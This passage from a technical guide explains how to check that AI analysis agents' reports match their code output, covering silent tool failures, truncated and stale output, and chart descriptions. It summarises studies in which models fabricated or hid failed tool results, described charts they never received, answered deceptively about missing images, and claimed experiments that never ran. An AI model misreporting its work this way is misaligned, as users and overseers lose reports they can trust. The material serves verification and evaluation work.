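top = churn[churn == churn.max()]

print("regions:", len(churn))
print("regions with churn above 8%:", len(high), sorted(high.index))
print("highest churn:", top.round(4).to_dict())
```

The output might be:

```
regions: 40
regions with churn above 8%: 3 ['Boise', 'Omaha', 'Tucson']
highest churn: {'Tucson': 0.0926}
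```

The model now has only a few values to copy, each next to its description. The total of 40 would show if a region had gone missing earlier in the analysis, and the last line would list every region that tied for first.

The same approach works for other claims that depend on several rows:

- **Ranks, maxima and minima:** compute them, and print the name of the row with the value.
- **Counts and lists:** print both, so that a checker can compare them.
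- **Differences between groups:** print the difference with the order of subtraction, such as "treatment minus control".
- **Words such as "all", "only" and "every month":** have the code test the condition and print any exceptions.

Code should also refer to columns by name. In one of Xing and colleagues' examples, a model chose the right operation for a table of baseball results but counted the sixth column as the fifth, so it would have changed the wrong data. When a table has many columns, the agent can print only the relevant ones or put each value on its own line with its heading.

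An agent that needs printed values in its next script, for instance to draw a chart, should load them from a file or use the existing variable instead of retyping them. Frontier models often failed at this kind of retyping in the test by Wen and colleagues. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) also warns that long context windows help a model access data but don't ensure that it reproduces them exactly.

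An agent that prints less may miss oddities in the data. The medal table records the Soviet Union's golds as "\*7\*". A program that sorted this column as text would put "\*7\*" below "0" and rank Austria first, with four golds. The agent should look at a few raw rows and the type of each column before it computes anything, and keep that inspection separate from the output it will quote.

Short output also helps whoever checks the report. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes an agent that correctly calculated a probability of 0.61 but also printed the first rows of a 55-column table. The automatic grader skipped this cluttered output and mistook a 2 in the code, which set the number of decimal places, for the agent's answer, so it marked the agent wrong. In another run, with the output arranged differently, the grader found 0.61 and marked the same calculation correct.

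## Outputs that failed, were cut short or are out of date

A model can copy a number correctly from an output and still mislead the reader. The run may have failed, the model may have received only part of the output, or the code or data may have changed since the run. Checking the number's digits and labels against the record won't reveal these problems, because they still match.

### Failures that look like success

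A signalled failure is one that the output identifies as a failure, for example with a traceback or a message that the code ran out of time. An unsignalled failure is a call that reports success but returns nothing usable. The code below, constructed for the loyalty example, checks whether any customer is in both groups:

```python
try:
    customers = pd.read_csv("customers_may.csv")
except FileNotFoundError:
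    customers = pd.DataFrame(columns=["id", "group", "cancelled"])

groups_per_customer = customers.groupby("id")["group"].nunique()
print("Customers in both groups:", (groups_per_customer > 1).sum())
```

If the file is missing, the code catches the error and substitutes an empty table. The last line then prints 0, just as it would if the company had divided its customers properly. If the agent writes "No customer appears in both groups", its statement matches the output, but no customers have been checked. Sums and counts are especially risky. The Python library pandas, which this code uses, gives 0 for the sum of an empty column, but gives NaN ("not a number") for the mean, which looks wrong.

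### How a model reports a failed call

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how a model replies to the user after each kind of failure. They wrote 1,024 questions about 16 fictional company systems, such as banking and stock control. The answer to each is one exact value that the model can get only from a tool. The test forces the model to call the tool, and every call returns the same unusable result, so retrying doesn't help. Most of the tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and fairly small Google model.

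A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave each answer one of four labels. Suppose the tool should return a churn rate but returns "#Zx!!" instead. These constructed answers show the differences:

| Label | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Honest report | "The churn rate came back unreadable, so I can't give it." |
| Unfaithful refusal | "I don't have permission to view churn rates." |
| Hedged | "Churn was #Zx!!, though this value may be corrupted." |
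| Fabrication | "Churn was 7.2%," or "Churn was #Zx!!" |

Sethi and colleagues call an answer dishonest if it is a fabrication or an unfaithful refusal. The label describes the answer, not the model's intentions, since a model that repeats "#Zx!!" without comment may not have noticed the problem. Only one of the 5,111 responses hedged.

The main results cover 688 of the questions and exclude the other 336, which asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so a refusal could have been true. When the prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's output, the model misreported 14.10% of the failures. The table shows the rate for each of the eight failure types, with 86 questions per type. The notebook cases are constructed.

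| Failure type | Similar case in a notebook | Misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Server error (signalled) | A cell crashes and prints a traceback | 0.0% |
| Timeout (signalled) | The harness stops a slow cell and reports it | 0.0% |
| Redacted value | A privacy step has replaced the figures with "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | A damaged file puts "#Zx!!" where a number should be | 23.3% |
| Stale or expired value | The code loads last month's saved results | 18.6% |
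| Wrong structure | The summary has no churn column | 14.0% |
| Empty result | A filter matches no rows, or the code catches an exception and returns nothing | 8.1% |
| Truncated result | The output stops before the row the agent needs | 3.5% |

The model reported all 172 signalled failures honestly but misreported 18.8% of the unsignalled ones. The overall misreporting rate therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of failures and is not an estimate of how often agents misreport failures in ordinary use.

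The results that misled the model most had something where the answer should be, even if only a placeholder. Truncation, which left the value visibly missing, misled it least. The 8.1% figure for empty results may be too low for notebooks, because the benchmark's example of an empty result includes a message that the query returned no rows, while the check for customers in both groups prints a plausible zero instead.

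A prompt with no instruction about tool output lowered the overall rate only to 10.17%. With the standard prompts of three widely used agent frameworks, the rates ranged from 12.06% to 24.67%, although two of these prompts were tested slightly differently. Sethi and colleagues also read the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

The study repeated part of the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. All three also fabricated more often under the prompt that told them to rely on the tool. The study included no current frontier model, so its exact rates may not apply to today's best agents. The evidence for the judge's accuracy is also limited, because one person checked only 30 of its labels.

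### Requiring the model to declare a failure

Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompt that required the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. The instruction listed what counts as a failure, including errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. The misreporting rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 answers, 92 improved and one got worse.

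Telling the model to verify the result worked less well. Adding that instruction lowered the rate to 6.54%, and substituting it for the instruction to rely on the tool lowered the rate to 4.51%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. The status line also helped with the three frameworks' own prompts, but between 3.56% and 6.09% of failures were still misreported.

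A program can search for the line and stop a report that depends on a failed call. When the model wrote FAILED, its answer was honest more than 99.6% of the time. But every call in the benchmark failed, so the experiment cannot show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good result. Developers would also need to test it on successful calls to find out.

### Filters that match nothing or do nothing

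A misspelt filter can also make a query fail without an error. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent slightly altered queries to commercial data services. One service reported success every time. It found 28,417 people when the query used "vp" for their rank and asked for companies with 51 to 200 employees. With "vice_president" instead of "vp", it returned zero. With "51-200" instead of "51,200" for the company size, it returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter.

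Twelve models then used such services to answer ordinary questions. They noticed the failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases they told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. Adding the accepted values to the tool's machine-readable description reduced the failure from 88 of 88 attempts to none of 89. Some of the researchers work for Monid, whose software connected the models to the services.

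Both mistakes are easy to make in pandas. If the data contains "treatment" and the code selects "Treatment", pandas returns an empty table without an error. A filter has no lasting effect if the code doesn't store its result. For example, `customers[~customers["is_test"]]` produces a table without the test accounts but leaves `customers` unchanged. The next cell then still includes the test accounts in its analysis and prints a result that looks normal. This mistake is harder to notice than an empty table, but printing the number of rows before and after each filter exposes both.

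### Output cut short on its way to the model

Code can run correctly and still show the model only part of its result. By default, pandas prints only the first five and last five rows of a table with more than 60 rows. It marks the gap with dots and prints the table's full size underneath. `head()` prints only the first five rows and doesn't indicate that any are missing, so an agent might take them for the whole table.

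The harness may then shorten the text again. In the fault-diagnosing agent that Sehgal and colleagues studied, the harness cut long results at a fixed length. The fields always came in the same order, so it kept removing the same ones. In 742 calls to one tool whose results were shortened, a list near the end reached the model 4.7% of the time, while the list beside it arrived 99.3% of the time. In an alphabetical table of regions, such a cut would repeatedly remove the regions at the end.

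The lost data did not always lead to wrong answers. In a controlled test, the agent had to identify the program causing a fault. That program was the busiest one, so it still appeared at the top of other tables, and the agent identified it in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it. However, the cut raised the typical number of tool calls from 53 to 68. When Sehgal and colleagues tried a case where the evidence appeared in only one place, the agent succeeded in none of five runs with the cut and three of six without it. These are few runs, but they suggest that an analysis agent is most likely to miss results that appear only once, such as the churn rate of a small region.

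A notice that output was cut short can help the agent recover the rest. In the coding-agent runs that *TurnCost* examined, some notices explained how to get the missing output, for example with a narrower search. Agents narrowed their request after 76.9% of these notices and after 44.0% of those that only said the output had been cut. The two kinds of notice may have appeared in different situations, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference.

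### Output that omits what the code knows

A tool can also complete a calculation correctly but print text that misdescribes it. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant that searches a historical archive of 17,807 documents. One of its tools returns at most 20 documents per search. The archive held 4,772 matches for 1920, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)".

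Jeffries calls the code that turns a tool's result into text a formatter, and describes a formatter as warped if its text misrepresents what the tool did. He found four kinds of defect:

- **Scope:** a tool reported that it had searched the full text when it had stopped after a million characters. In one document, the search term first appeared 72 characters later.
- **Completeness:** the count covered only the documents that the tool had fetched.
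- **Uncertainty:** a tool estimated a page number but presented it as exact.
- **Provenance:** documents and page scans had separate numbering systems, but the output did not identify which one a number belonged to.

To measure the effect, Jeffries wrote two descriptions of the same tool result for each of 40 cases. One used the warped wording and the other supplied the missing facts. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every version five times, for 1,200 answers in total. Two models graded the answers against lists of claims that the evidence did not support, and a person settled their disagreements. Jeffries used eight cases to refine the grading instructions and based the main results on the other 32:

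| Defect | Unsupported claims with warped wording | With clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 100% | 8% |
| Completeness | 62% | 0% |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 20% |
| Provenance | 100% | 94% |

The completeness figure is lower partly because the graders accepted "the search returned 20 documents". They objected only if the model gave 20 as the total for the archive.

When users asked for a scan number that the output did not contain, models usually gave them the document number instead, and clearly labelling it as a document number barely helped. Jeffries recommends having the software reject the wrong kind of number, because better wording was not enough.

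Jeffries chose cases with known problems, so these percentages show what happens when a defect is present and don't measure how common such defects are. The models also could not investigate further. Some of the clear versions also told the model how to handle the missing information, so the improvement did not come from the added facts alone.

A second model that reads the same output has the same problem. Jeffries gave three models the same 30 false answers involving the first three defects. All three accepted every answer when shown the warped output and rejected every answer when shown the clear output.

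An analysis agent often creates its own formatter when it writes a print statement. Suppose it selects the 20 customer segments with the highest churn, then prints `"Segments found:"` and the length of that list. The output will be 20 even if the company has 1,000 segments. The print statement should include the total and how the code chose the 20. To find existing defects, Jeffries asked coding agents to compare every formatter in a program with what its code does. They found problems in two popular open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and OpenClaw's maintainers accepted his fix.

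### Output from code that has since changed

Stale output is output left over from code or data that has since changed. In this constructed notebook, the agent runs all five cells, then finds that the data includes the company's test accounts. It changes the filter in cell 3 and reruns cells 3 and 4, but not cell 5.

| Cell | Current code | Execution count | Saved output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `customers = pd.read_csv("customers.csv")` | 1 | None |
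| 2 | `customers["is_test"].sum()` | 2 | 282 |
| 3 | `kept = customers[~customers["is_test"]]` (previously `kept = customers`) | 6 | None |
| 4 | `kept["group"].value_counts()` | 7 | control 4871, treatment 4846 |
| 5 | `kept.groupby("group")["cancelled"].mean().round(4)` | 5 | control 0.0804, treatment 0.0713 |

The agent reports that, without the test accounts, the treatment group had 4,846 customers and 7.13% of them cancelled. The customer count is current, but the percentage still includes the test accounts. Rerunning cell 5 would give 7.35%. Tracing the 7.13% by its label would not reveal the error, because cell 5 does calculate treatment churn from a table called `kept`.

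FlowBook, the notebook tool by Freund and colleagues, finds such cells automatically. It records which variables and table columns each cell reads and writes. When someone reruns a cell, FlowBook marks a later cell as stale if it reads or writes anything that the rerun cell writes now or wrote the time before. In symbols, rerunning cell $i$ makes cell $j$ stale if:

$$j > i \quad \text{and} \quad (W_i \cup W'_i) \cap (R_j \cup W_j) \neq \emptyset$$

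Here $W_i$ is the set of things cell $i$ wrote in its previous run, $W'_i$ is the set it writes now, and $R_j$ and $W_j$ are the sets that cell $j$ reads and writes. In the example, cell 3 writes `kept` and cell 5 reads it, so cell 5 becomes stale. The rule includes $W_i$ because a cell may stop creating a variable, but the old value stays in memory and later cells keep using it. In that case, FlowBook also marks the nearest earlier cell that wrote the variable, since rerunning that cell restores the right value.

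Rerunning the stale cell doesn't always fix the problem. A cell that overwrites its own input can apply a conversion twice, as with the churn rate that became 804, and every later cell then uses the wrong value. FlowBook prevents this by blocking any cell that changes data that it or an earlier cell has read.

Freund and colleagues ran 61 public notebooks from top to bottom, and FlowBook flagged 203 of the 999 cells. Later reruns changed a visible output for 126 of the flagged cells. These counts measure how easily a notebook can go wrong, not how many published results were stale. People wrote most or all of the notebooks for data-science competitions, so agents' notebooks may differ.

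A crash can do the same kind of damage, even though it signals a failure. Wang, Hernández López and colleagues (2026) explain in *CRANE-LLM* that a cell may change some variables before reaching the line that fails. Suppose a cell converts spending from cents to dollars and then crashes on a misspelt column name. If the agent corrects the name and reruns only that cell, it divides spending by 100 a second time. The second run prints no error, and its output is new but wrong. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 74% of notebooks contained cells that could corrupt the kernel's state.

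Result files can also be out of date. If a script crashes before it saves its table, the file from the previous run stays on disk. An agent that opens the file without checking its timestamp will report the old results.

### Losing track of earlier decisions

In a long analysis, an agent also has to keep track of which definitions and filters apply. A user might remove the test accounts, ask for one result with them included, and later return to the original definition of churn. The agent can run new code without errors and still use the wrong filter or definition.

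In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 68 tasks based on real data-analysis notebooks. The tasks contain 2,225 requests, or about 33 each, and the code environment stays open throughout each task. Of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average accuracy of 48.45%. Across the models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task. Later requests usually depend on more earlier work, so the drop reflects both harder questions and accumulated mistakes.

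| Type of request | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Create a new definition or result | 44.4% |
| Change a definition from now on | 32.2% |
| Try a different assumption for one answer only | 28.5% |
| Return to an earlier version | 22.2% |

Xu and colleagues used an AI agent to classify the errors, and human annotators agreed with it on 81.5% of a sample they labelled without seeing its answers. For each model, between 52% and 69% of errors came from the length of the analysis. The most common were errors carried over from an earlier step. Agents also often chose or restored the wrong version, but less often forgot earlier information altogether.

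The benchmark measures whether answers are correct, not whether they are faithful. But if a report gives the current definition beside a number computed with an older one, the claim is unfaithful as well as incorrect.

Agents also checked less as the tasks went on, taking about 4.3 fewer steps per request by the end. Xu and colleagues tested whether it would help to clear GPT-5.4's variables once during each task while keeping the conversation. This slightly improved results on tasks where the agent had been doing badly, and made them much worse where it had been doing well. Some of this pattern could be chance, because they grouped the tasks by their scores in the original run, and an unusually bad run tends to improve on a second attempt even if nothing has changed.

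### Checking that an output is complete and current

The most thorough check is to rerun the analysis from a clean start. The checker saves a copy of the original record, moves the old result files elsewhere, restarts the kernel, runs every cell in order and compares each reported number with the new output. For the loyalty report, this would correct 7.13% to 7.35% and reveal the double conversion and the old result file.

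Rerunning code can give a different result even if the original output was not stale, since random numbers, newer software or updated data can change the result. Freund and colleagues cite a study by Pimentel and colleagues in which only 4% of 1.4 million public notebooks gave identical results when rerun. Fixing the random seed and recording software versions removes some of these differences.

For an analysis that takes hours, the checker can start with the execution counts, which increase down the page in a notebook run from top to bottom. In the example, cell 5 has a count of 5 and cell 3 has a count of 6, so cell 3 ran after cell 5, and cell 5's output may be stale. It is stale only if cell 5 depends on something that changed. Outputs can also be stale when the counts are in order, because someone may have edited a cell without rerunning it, and the count starts again when the kernel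 restarts.

A stamp on each output makes this easier to check. The harness can add the run number, short codes that identify the exact script and data file, and the number of rows used:

```
[run 8 | code 3f9a | data c41e | rows 4846] churn, treatment: 0.0735
```

If the report quotes run 5 and the filter changed in run 6, the checker knows to investigate. The harness should create the stamp, because the model could copy an old one. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) keeps append-only logs of 1,445 machine-learning trials as evidence, and a notebook regenerates the tables and figures from those logs.

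None of this catches an unsignalled failure, because a clean rerun will load the same empty table or apply the same misspelt filter. The code has to test for these problems and stop when it finds one:

```python
customers = pd.read_csv("customers.csv")
treated = customers[customers["group"] == "treatment"]

assert len(treated) > 0, "No customers in the treatment group"
assert treated["cancelled"].notna().all(), "Blank cancellation fields"
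```

Each `assert` line stops the code with an error message if its condition is false. The last line would have caught the blank fields that inflated the churn rates in the loyalty example. Such tests turn unsignalled failures into signalled ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash always reported signalled failures honestly under the same prompt. Sethi and colleagues propose making this change in the tools themselves but have not yet tested it.

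If the agent continues despite a problem, the report should mention the problem. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* similarly recommends keeping the limitations of scientific tools visible in the final output. For the loyalty offer, that could mean writing "7.13% of treatment customers with a recorded status cancelled" instead of "7.13% of treatment customers cancelled".

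## Describing trends that a plot does not show

An agent can describe a plot incorrectly even when the plot is complete and up to date. In the loyalty example, the agent wrote that the gap in churn "widened every month", although the two plotted lines crossed in the third month.

The agent may have saved the chart without looking at it and described what it expected to see, in which case the harness should return the image to the agent. It may have looked but misread the lines, much as models misread tables, in which case it should compute the trend from the data. Or it may have read the chart correctly but claimed too much, for example by writing that a gap widened "every month" when it widened only in the last four. In that case, it should reword the sentence or find more evidence.

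### Checking whether the model received the image

A model sees a chart only if the harness sends it the image. In Python, `plt.savefig("churn.png")` writes a file and prints nothing. In a notebook, Jupyter stores the image along with a line of text such as `<Figure size 640x480 with 1 Axes>`, and some harnesses forward only the text. The saved notebook shows the chart whether or not the harness forwarded the image, so the checker needs the log of what the harness sent to tell whether the model saw it.

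| What the log contains | What the model could use |
|---|---|
| A call that saved the chart, with no later call that opened the file | The code and any printed numbers |
| Only a line of text in place of the chart | The code and any printed numbers |
| A description of the chart by another model | That description |
| The image, sent before the agent wrote the sentence | The chart itself |

If the log contains the image, the checker should confirm that it is the version in the report, because agents often redraw charts. The harness may also have removed an older image from the context before the agent wrote about it.

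These arrangements vary between systems. In the research system that Miyai and colleagues built, a vision model describes the plots for the writing agent, so an error in a description can pass into the paper. Wang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis*, tested agents in several setups, including one that returned only printed text and one that returned images but hid the printed text. They also measured how often a call returned a valid chart image, which is useful for any harness to log.

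A model sometimes describes a chart that did not appear. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied 60 sessions in which people with no training in data visualisation made charts with ChatGPT. They then gave the opening prompts to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude built interactive dashboards, some of which failed to load or contained no data, and in several cases it described the missing chart anyway. It told one user about "the strong downward slope you see" between engine power and fuel economy when the chart was empty. The claim was probably true of the data, since more powerful cars tend to use more fuel, but the user could not have seen a slope.

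### Answering questions about missing images

Developers can test for this behaviour by asking about a chart without including the image. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports such a test with questions from CharXiv, a benchmark of charts from scientific papers. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. By that definition, o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the newer gpt-5-thinking.

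OpenAI had trained the newer model on tasks with missing inputs, including images, and rewarded it for saying that it could not do them. This training probably explains much of the improvement, but it also resembled the test. An analysis agent may find a missing image harder to notice, because it has just run the plotting code and can infer from it what the chart should contain, so the 9% figure may be too low for such agents.

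OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test based on conversations representative of recent use. OpenAI had the new model rewrite the final reply in each conversation, then automatically labelled the replies for deceptive behaviour. This is closer to everyday use, but OpenAI treats the estimates mainly as a way to notice if a new model has become much worse. They do not replace a test in which every image is missing.

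A model can also answer correctly without looking at an image. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 on a study of benchmarks that combine images with text. On medical benchmarks, models reached up to 99% of their usual accuracy using only the text. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it outperformed the frontier models and radiologists.

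Charts have the same problem, although these questions were not about charts. An agent can often guess a trend from the title or work it out from printed numbers. To test whether the agent is using the image, a developer can hide the printed numbers and replace the chart with one that shows the opposite trend. If the description stays the same, the agent is not relying on the chart.

### Claiming more than the figure shows

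Miyai and colleagues list misinterpreted figures among the main problems in the papers their system wrote. They found that the writing agent tended to claim a method worked better than the figure showed. The same papers also described experiments that never ran, which is a more serious fault.

One paper proposed a better way to detect whether a text was in a language model's training data, and described "dramatic distributional changes" between two histograms of the scores. The researchers commented that the difference was not dramatic and was hard to see from the figure alone. The paper's own results support them, since the chance that the method scored a random training text above a random other text rose only from 68.4% to 70.0%.

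The same paper charted how the new method's results varied with one setting, and claimed that the method beat the older one at every value. The system had not tested the older method across those values, so the chart could not support the comparison.

Another paper proposed a method for recognising images unlike those a model was trained on. It cited a figure as evidence that the method separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than an older method, but the figure plotted only the new method. The paper's results table did support the comparison, showing that the older method misclassified 42.0% of unfamiliar images as familiar and the new method misclassified 31.5%. A checker should therefore reject the figure as evidence but look elsewhere in the record before rejecting the claim.

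The system's instructions may have encouraged exaggeration. Its prompt for reviewing drafts told the model to report biased interpretations of plots, but also to suggest ways to make claims "more compelling" instead of flagging them as overstated. It is unclear how much this affected the papers.

Chatbots make similar errors. Lee and colleagues counted insights that came from the data but could not be supported by the chart, such as a comment on film budgets beside a chart of returns on investment. They found 12 such insights from ChatGPT, 13 from Claude and 4 from Gemini across 60 opening responses from each system. Users are unlikely to catch many of these, since participants tried to verify the data only three times in the 60 ChatGPT sessions.

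A chart can also mislead the model and the reader. Among the 178 charts ChatGPT made in the study, the coders recorded 50 cases of truncated axes, which can make a small change look large. Claude sometimes left out data points without saying so. In two ChatGPT sessions, almost identical charts of film budgets and revenues showed opposite trends because one plotted the yearly average and the other the yearly total. A description could accurately match either chart, so a claim about a trend needs to specify which statistic was plotted.

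### Asking models to label their own claims

One possible safeguard is to make the model state what each claim is based on. Eliza and Rahman (2026), in *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout to describe 102 charts and give every claim one of three labels. These constructed examples show the difference:

| Label | Basis of the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
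| Direct | The input states it | "Churn was 7.1% in August." |
| Derived | The model calculated or inferred it from the input | "Churn fell by 0.9 points between January and August." |
| Speculative | The model used outside information | "Customers stayed because they valued the rewards." |

Each model described each chart four times: from the image with supporting material such as a data table or caption, from the material alone, from the image alone, and from the image with a prompt stating that supporting material existed but had been withheld. This produced 1,224 descriptions containing 17,755 labelled claims.

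The prompt called for a section on the chart's real-world significance, and the models labelled 73.9% of the claims there as speculative, compared with 13.8% in the section on contextual insights. This suggests that models can often detect when they go beyond a chart, although the study did not verify the labels.

The models' other self-assessments were less encouraging. Before describing each chart, the models rated how much evidence they had on a scale from 0 to 5. All three gave higher ratings when the prompt stated that supporting material had been withheld, although the image was the same. GPT-5.4's average rose from 1.83 to 2.86.

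Eliza and Rahman also checked the numbers in direct claims for the 76 charts with machine-readable data. Of 4,210 numbers, 3,264 (77.5%) matched a value in the data. This percentage doesn't measure accuracy. The program accepted any difference of up to 0.5, or 2% of the value if that was larger, so a claim of 0.5 would have matched a churn rate of 0.0713. It also accepted values from the wrong month or group. However, some unmatched numbers may have been correct calculations, because the prompt allowed models to label certain calculated values as direct.

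Adding the supporting material to the image raised the match rate by 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 6.6 for Llama. Gemini's gain of 1.7 points could have been due to chance. Some gain is unsurprising because the material contained the values the program searched for. Adding the image to the material gave no consistent benefit, and Gemini's match rate fell by 4.8 points. An agent quoting a number should therefore read it from the data rather than the chart.

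### When agents use charts

Charts are more useful for noticing a pattern than for measuring it. Wang and colleagues gave agents 200 questions about business data, and a model scored their answers against known findings. Agents that could see only their charts scored slightly higher than agents that could see only printed text. Charts worked better for spotting changes over time, patterns and anomalies, while text worked better for looking up numbers and checking conditions.

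When the agents could use both, their habits depended on the model:

| Model | Tasks using only text | Tasks using text and charts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 102 | 98 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 143 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 198 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 198 | 2 |

No model relied on charts alone for any task. The agents did not consistently switch to charts on the questions where charts helped most.

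Wang and colleagues then built ChartMind, a library of written advice that agents can consult during an analysis. The advice covers how to choose and verify calculations and when to use charts. On a benchmark of analytical reports, ChartMind raised accuracy by an average of 2.76 points across the four models. GPT-5.6 Luna's visualisation score rose from 7.66 to 27.61.

The increase in charts accounts for only part of the gain in accuracy. In a separate comparison, the advice about calculations raised accuracy by 3.70 points on its own, and the advice about charts raised it by 2.70. The benchmark also grades the quality of the report, so it doesn't show whether each sentence about a chart was faithful to that chart.

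### Turning trend words into numbers

A checker can test most descriptions of a trend without looking at the chart, by replacing the description with something measurable.

1. **Identify the claim.** Find words such as "steady" or "sharp", and write down the series, the period, the time unit and the statistic. Daily figures may go up and down constantly even when monthly totals rise every time.
2. **Choose the test before seeing the values.** Decide which quantity the word implies and what result would contradict it. Otherwise it is easy to choose a definition that fits.
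3. **Get the plotted values.** In Matplotlib, a common Python plotting library, `line.get_ydata()` returns the values of a plotted line. These may differ from the original data if the code filtered or smoothed it.
4. **Compute the quantity and compare it with the sentence.** If the claim fails, replace the trend word with the numbers or a more accurate description.

| Wording | What to compute | What contradicts it |
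|---|---|---|
| "Rose overall" | Last value minus first, and the slope | Both are zero or negative |
| "Grew steadily" | Rises, falls, reversals and the largest rise | Frequent reversals, or one rise that accounts for most of the growth |
| "Rose sharply" | Change as a percentage of the first value | A change below the chosen threshold |
| "Stayed stable" | Highest value minus lowest | A range above the chosen limit |
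| "The gap widened every month" | Size of the gap in each month | Any month in which it did not grow |

A reversal is a rise followed by a fall, or a fall followed by a rise. The slope is the average change per time step along the straight line that best fits the data:

$$b = \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the value at time $t_i$, and $\bar{t}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. If the slope and the change from the first value to the last have opposite signs, "rose overall" is ambiguous, and the sentence should give the two values it compares.

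Suppose an agent plots the number of orders that used the loyalty offer each month and writes "Orders grew steadily from January to August." The plotted values are:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 400 | 412 | 405 | 398 | 461 | 455 | 463 | 458 |
| Change | | +12 | -7 | -7 | +63 | -6 | +8 | -5 |

This code tests the claim:

```python
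import numpy as np
import pandas as pd

orders = pd.Series([400, 412, 405, 398, 461, 455, 463, 458])
steps = orders.diff().dropna()
signs = np.sign(steps[steps != 0])

print("last minus first:", orders.iloc[-1] - orders.iloc[0])
print("slope per month:", round(np.polyfit(range(len(orders)), orders, 1)[0], 1))
print("rises:", (steps > 0).sum(), "falls:", (steps < 0).sum())
print("reversals:", (signs.diff().dropna() != 0).sum())
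print("largest rise:", int(steps.max()))
```

It prints:

```
last minus first: 58
slope per month: 10.4
rises: 3 falls: 4
reversals: 5
largest rise: 63
```

Both the difference and the slope are positive, so orders did grow, but not steadily. Orders fell more often than they rose and changed direction five times out of a possible six. The rise in May was larger than the growth over the whole period, because the other six changes add up to a fall of 5.

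A checker who looked only at the slope would miss the jump between April and May. The straight line fits fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.72, because the values are all low before May and all high from May onwards. A more accurate sentence would be "Orders jumped from 398 in April to 461 in May and changed little in the other months."

Smoothing can hide the jump. If the agent had plotted a three-month moving average, the values would have been about 406, 405, 421, 438, 460 and 459, and the single jump would have looked like a fairly even climb over three months. "Steady growth" would describe most of that line reasonably well, but it would still be wrong about the orders. If the code smoothed the data, the checker should run the test on both the plotted values and the original ones.

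None of these quantities can test an explanation. If the agent adds that orders rose "because of the May advertising campaign", the checker should treat this as a separate claim and look for an analysis that supports it, such as a comparison with customers who did not see the campaign.

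## Having a second model check the report against the record

Checking every number, comparison and trend word by hand is slow, so developers often give the job to a model judge. In *RECLAIM*, Claude Sonnet 5 audited each run in minutes, reading logs, saved files and dozens to hundreds of tool calls. It was instructed to treat the agent's report as a set of unverified claims. Three people also graded the 396 runs without seeing the model's scores. The model's decisions about which runs had reproduced the original result agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82.

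### What the judge can see

A developer can give the judge the report alone, the report with the code and its outputs, or the whole record and the ability to run code. With the report alone, the judge can find only contradictions within the text and claims that seem implausible.

A judge that cannot see the evidence may also be influenced by how well a report is written. *VERITYGATE* (2026), which tests descriptions that models write from structured data, used a judge that could not see the data. The judge preferred fluent descriptions with unsupported claims to ones that had passed a mechanical check, and it chose whichever description came first in 83% of calls.

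Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much the record helps a model detect four flaws in method. They used projects from two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. When a flaw was rare, they inserted it themselves, for instance by changing the code so that the training data included the test data, and then altering the logs to match. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each project contained the flaw, using either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

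| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Clean projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Choosing flattering metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

The judge's overall F1 was 0.48 with the paper alone and 0.75 when it also had the logs and code. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and flagging every project would give an F1 of 0.67, so the paper alone gave the judge almost no useful information. With the logs and code, it found 78.3% of the flaws but still raised many false alarms. At these rates, if only one project in ten had a flaw, fewer than a quarter of the judge's flags would be correct.

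The experiment added the logs and the code together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. The flaws were errors of method, which are harder to recognise than a misquoted number. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also now an old model.

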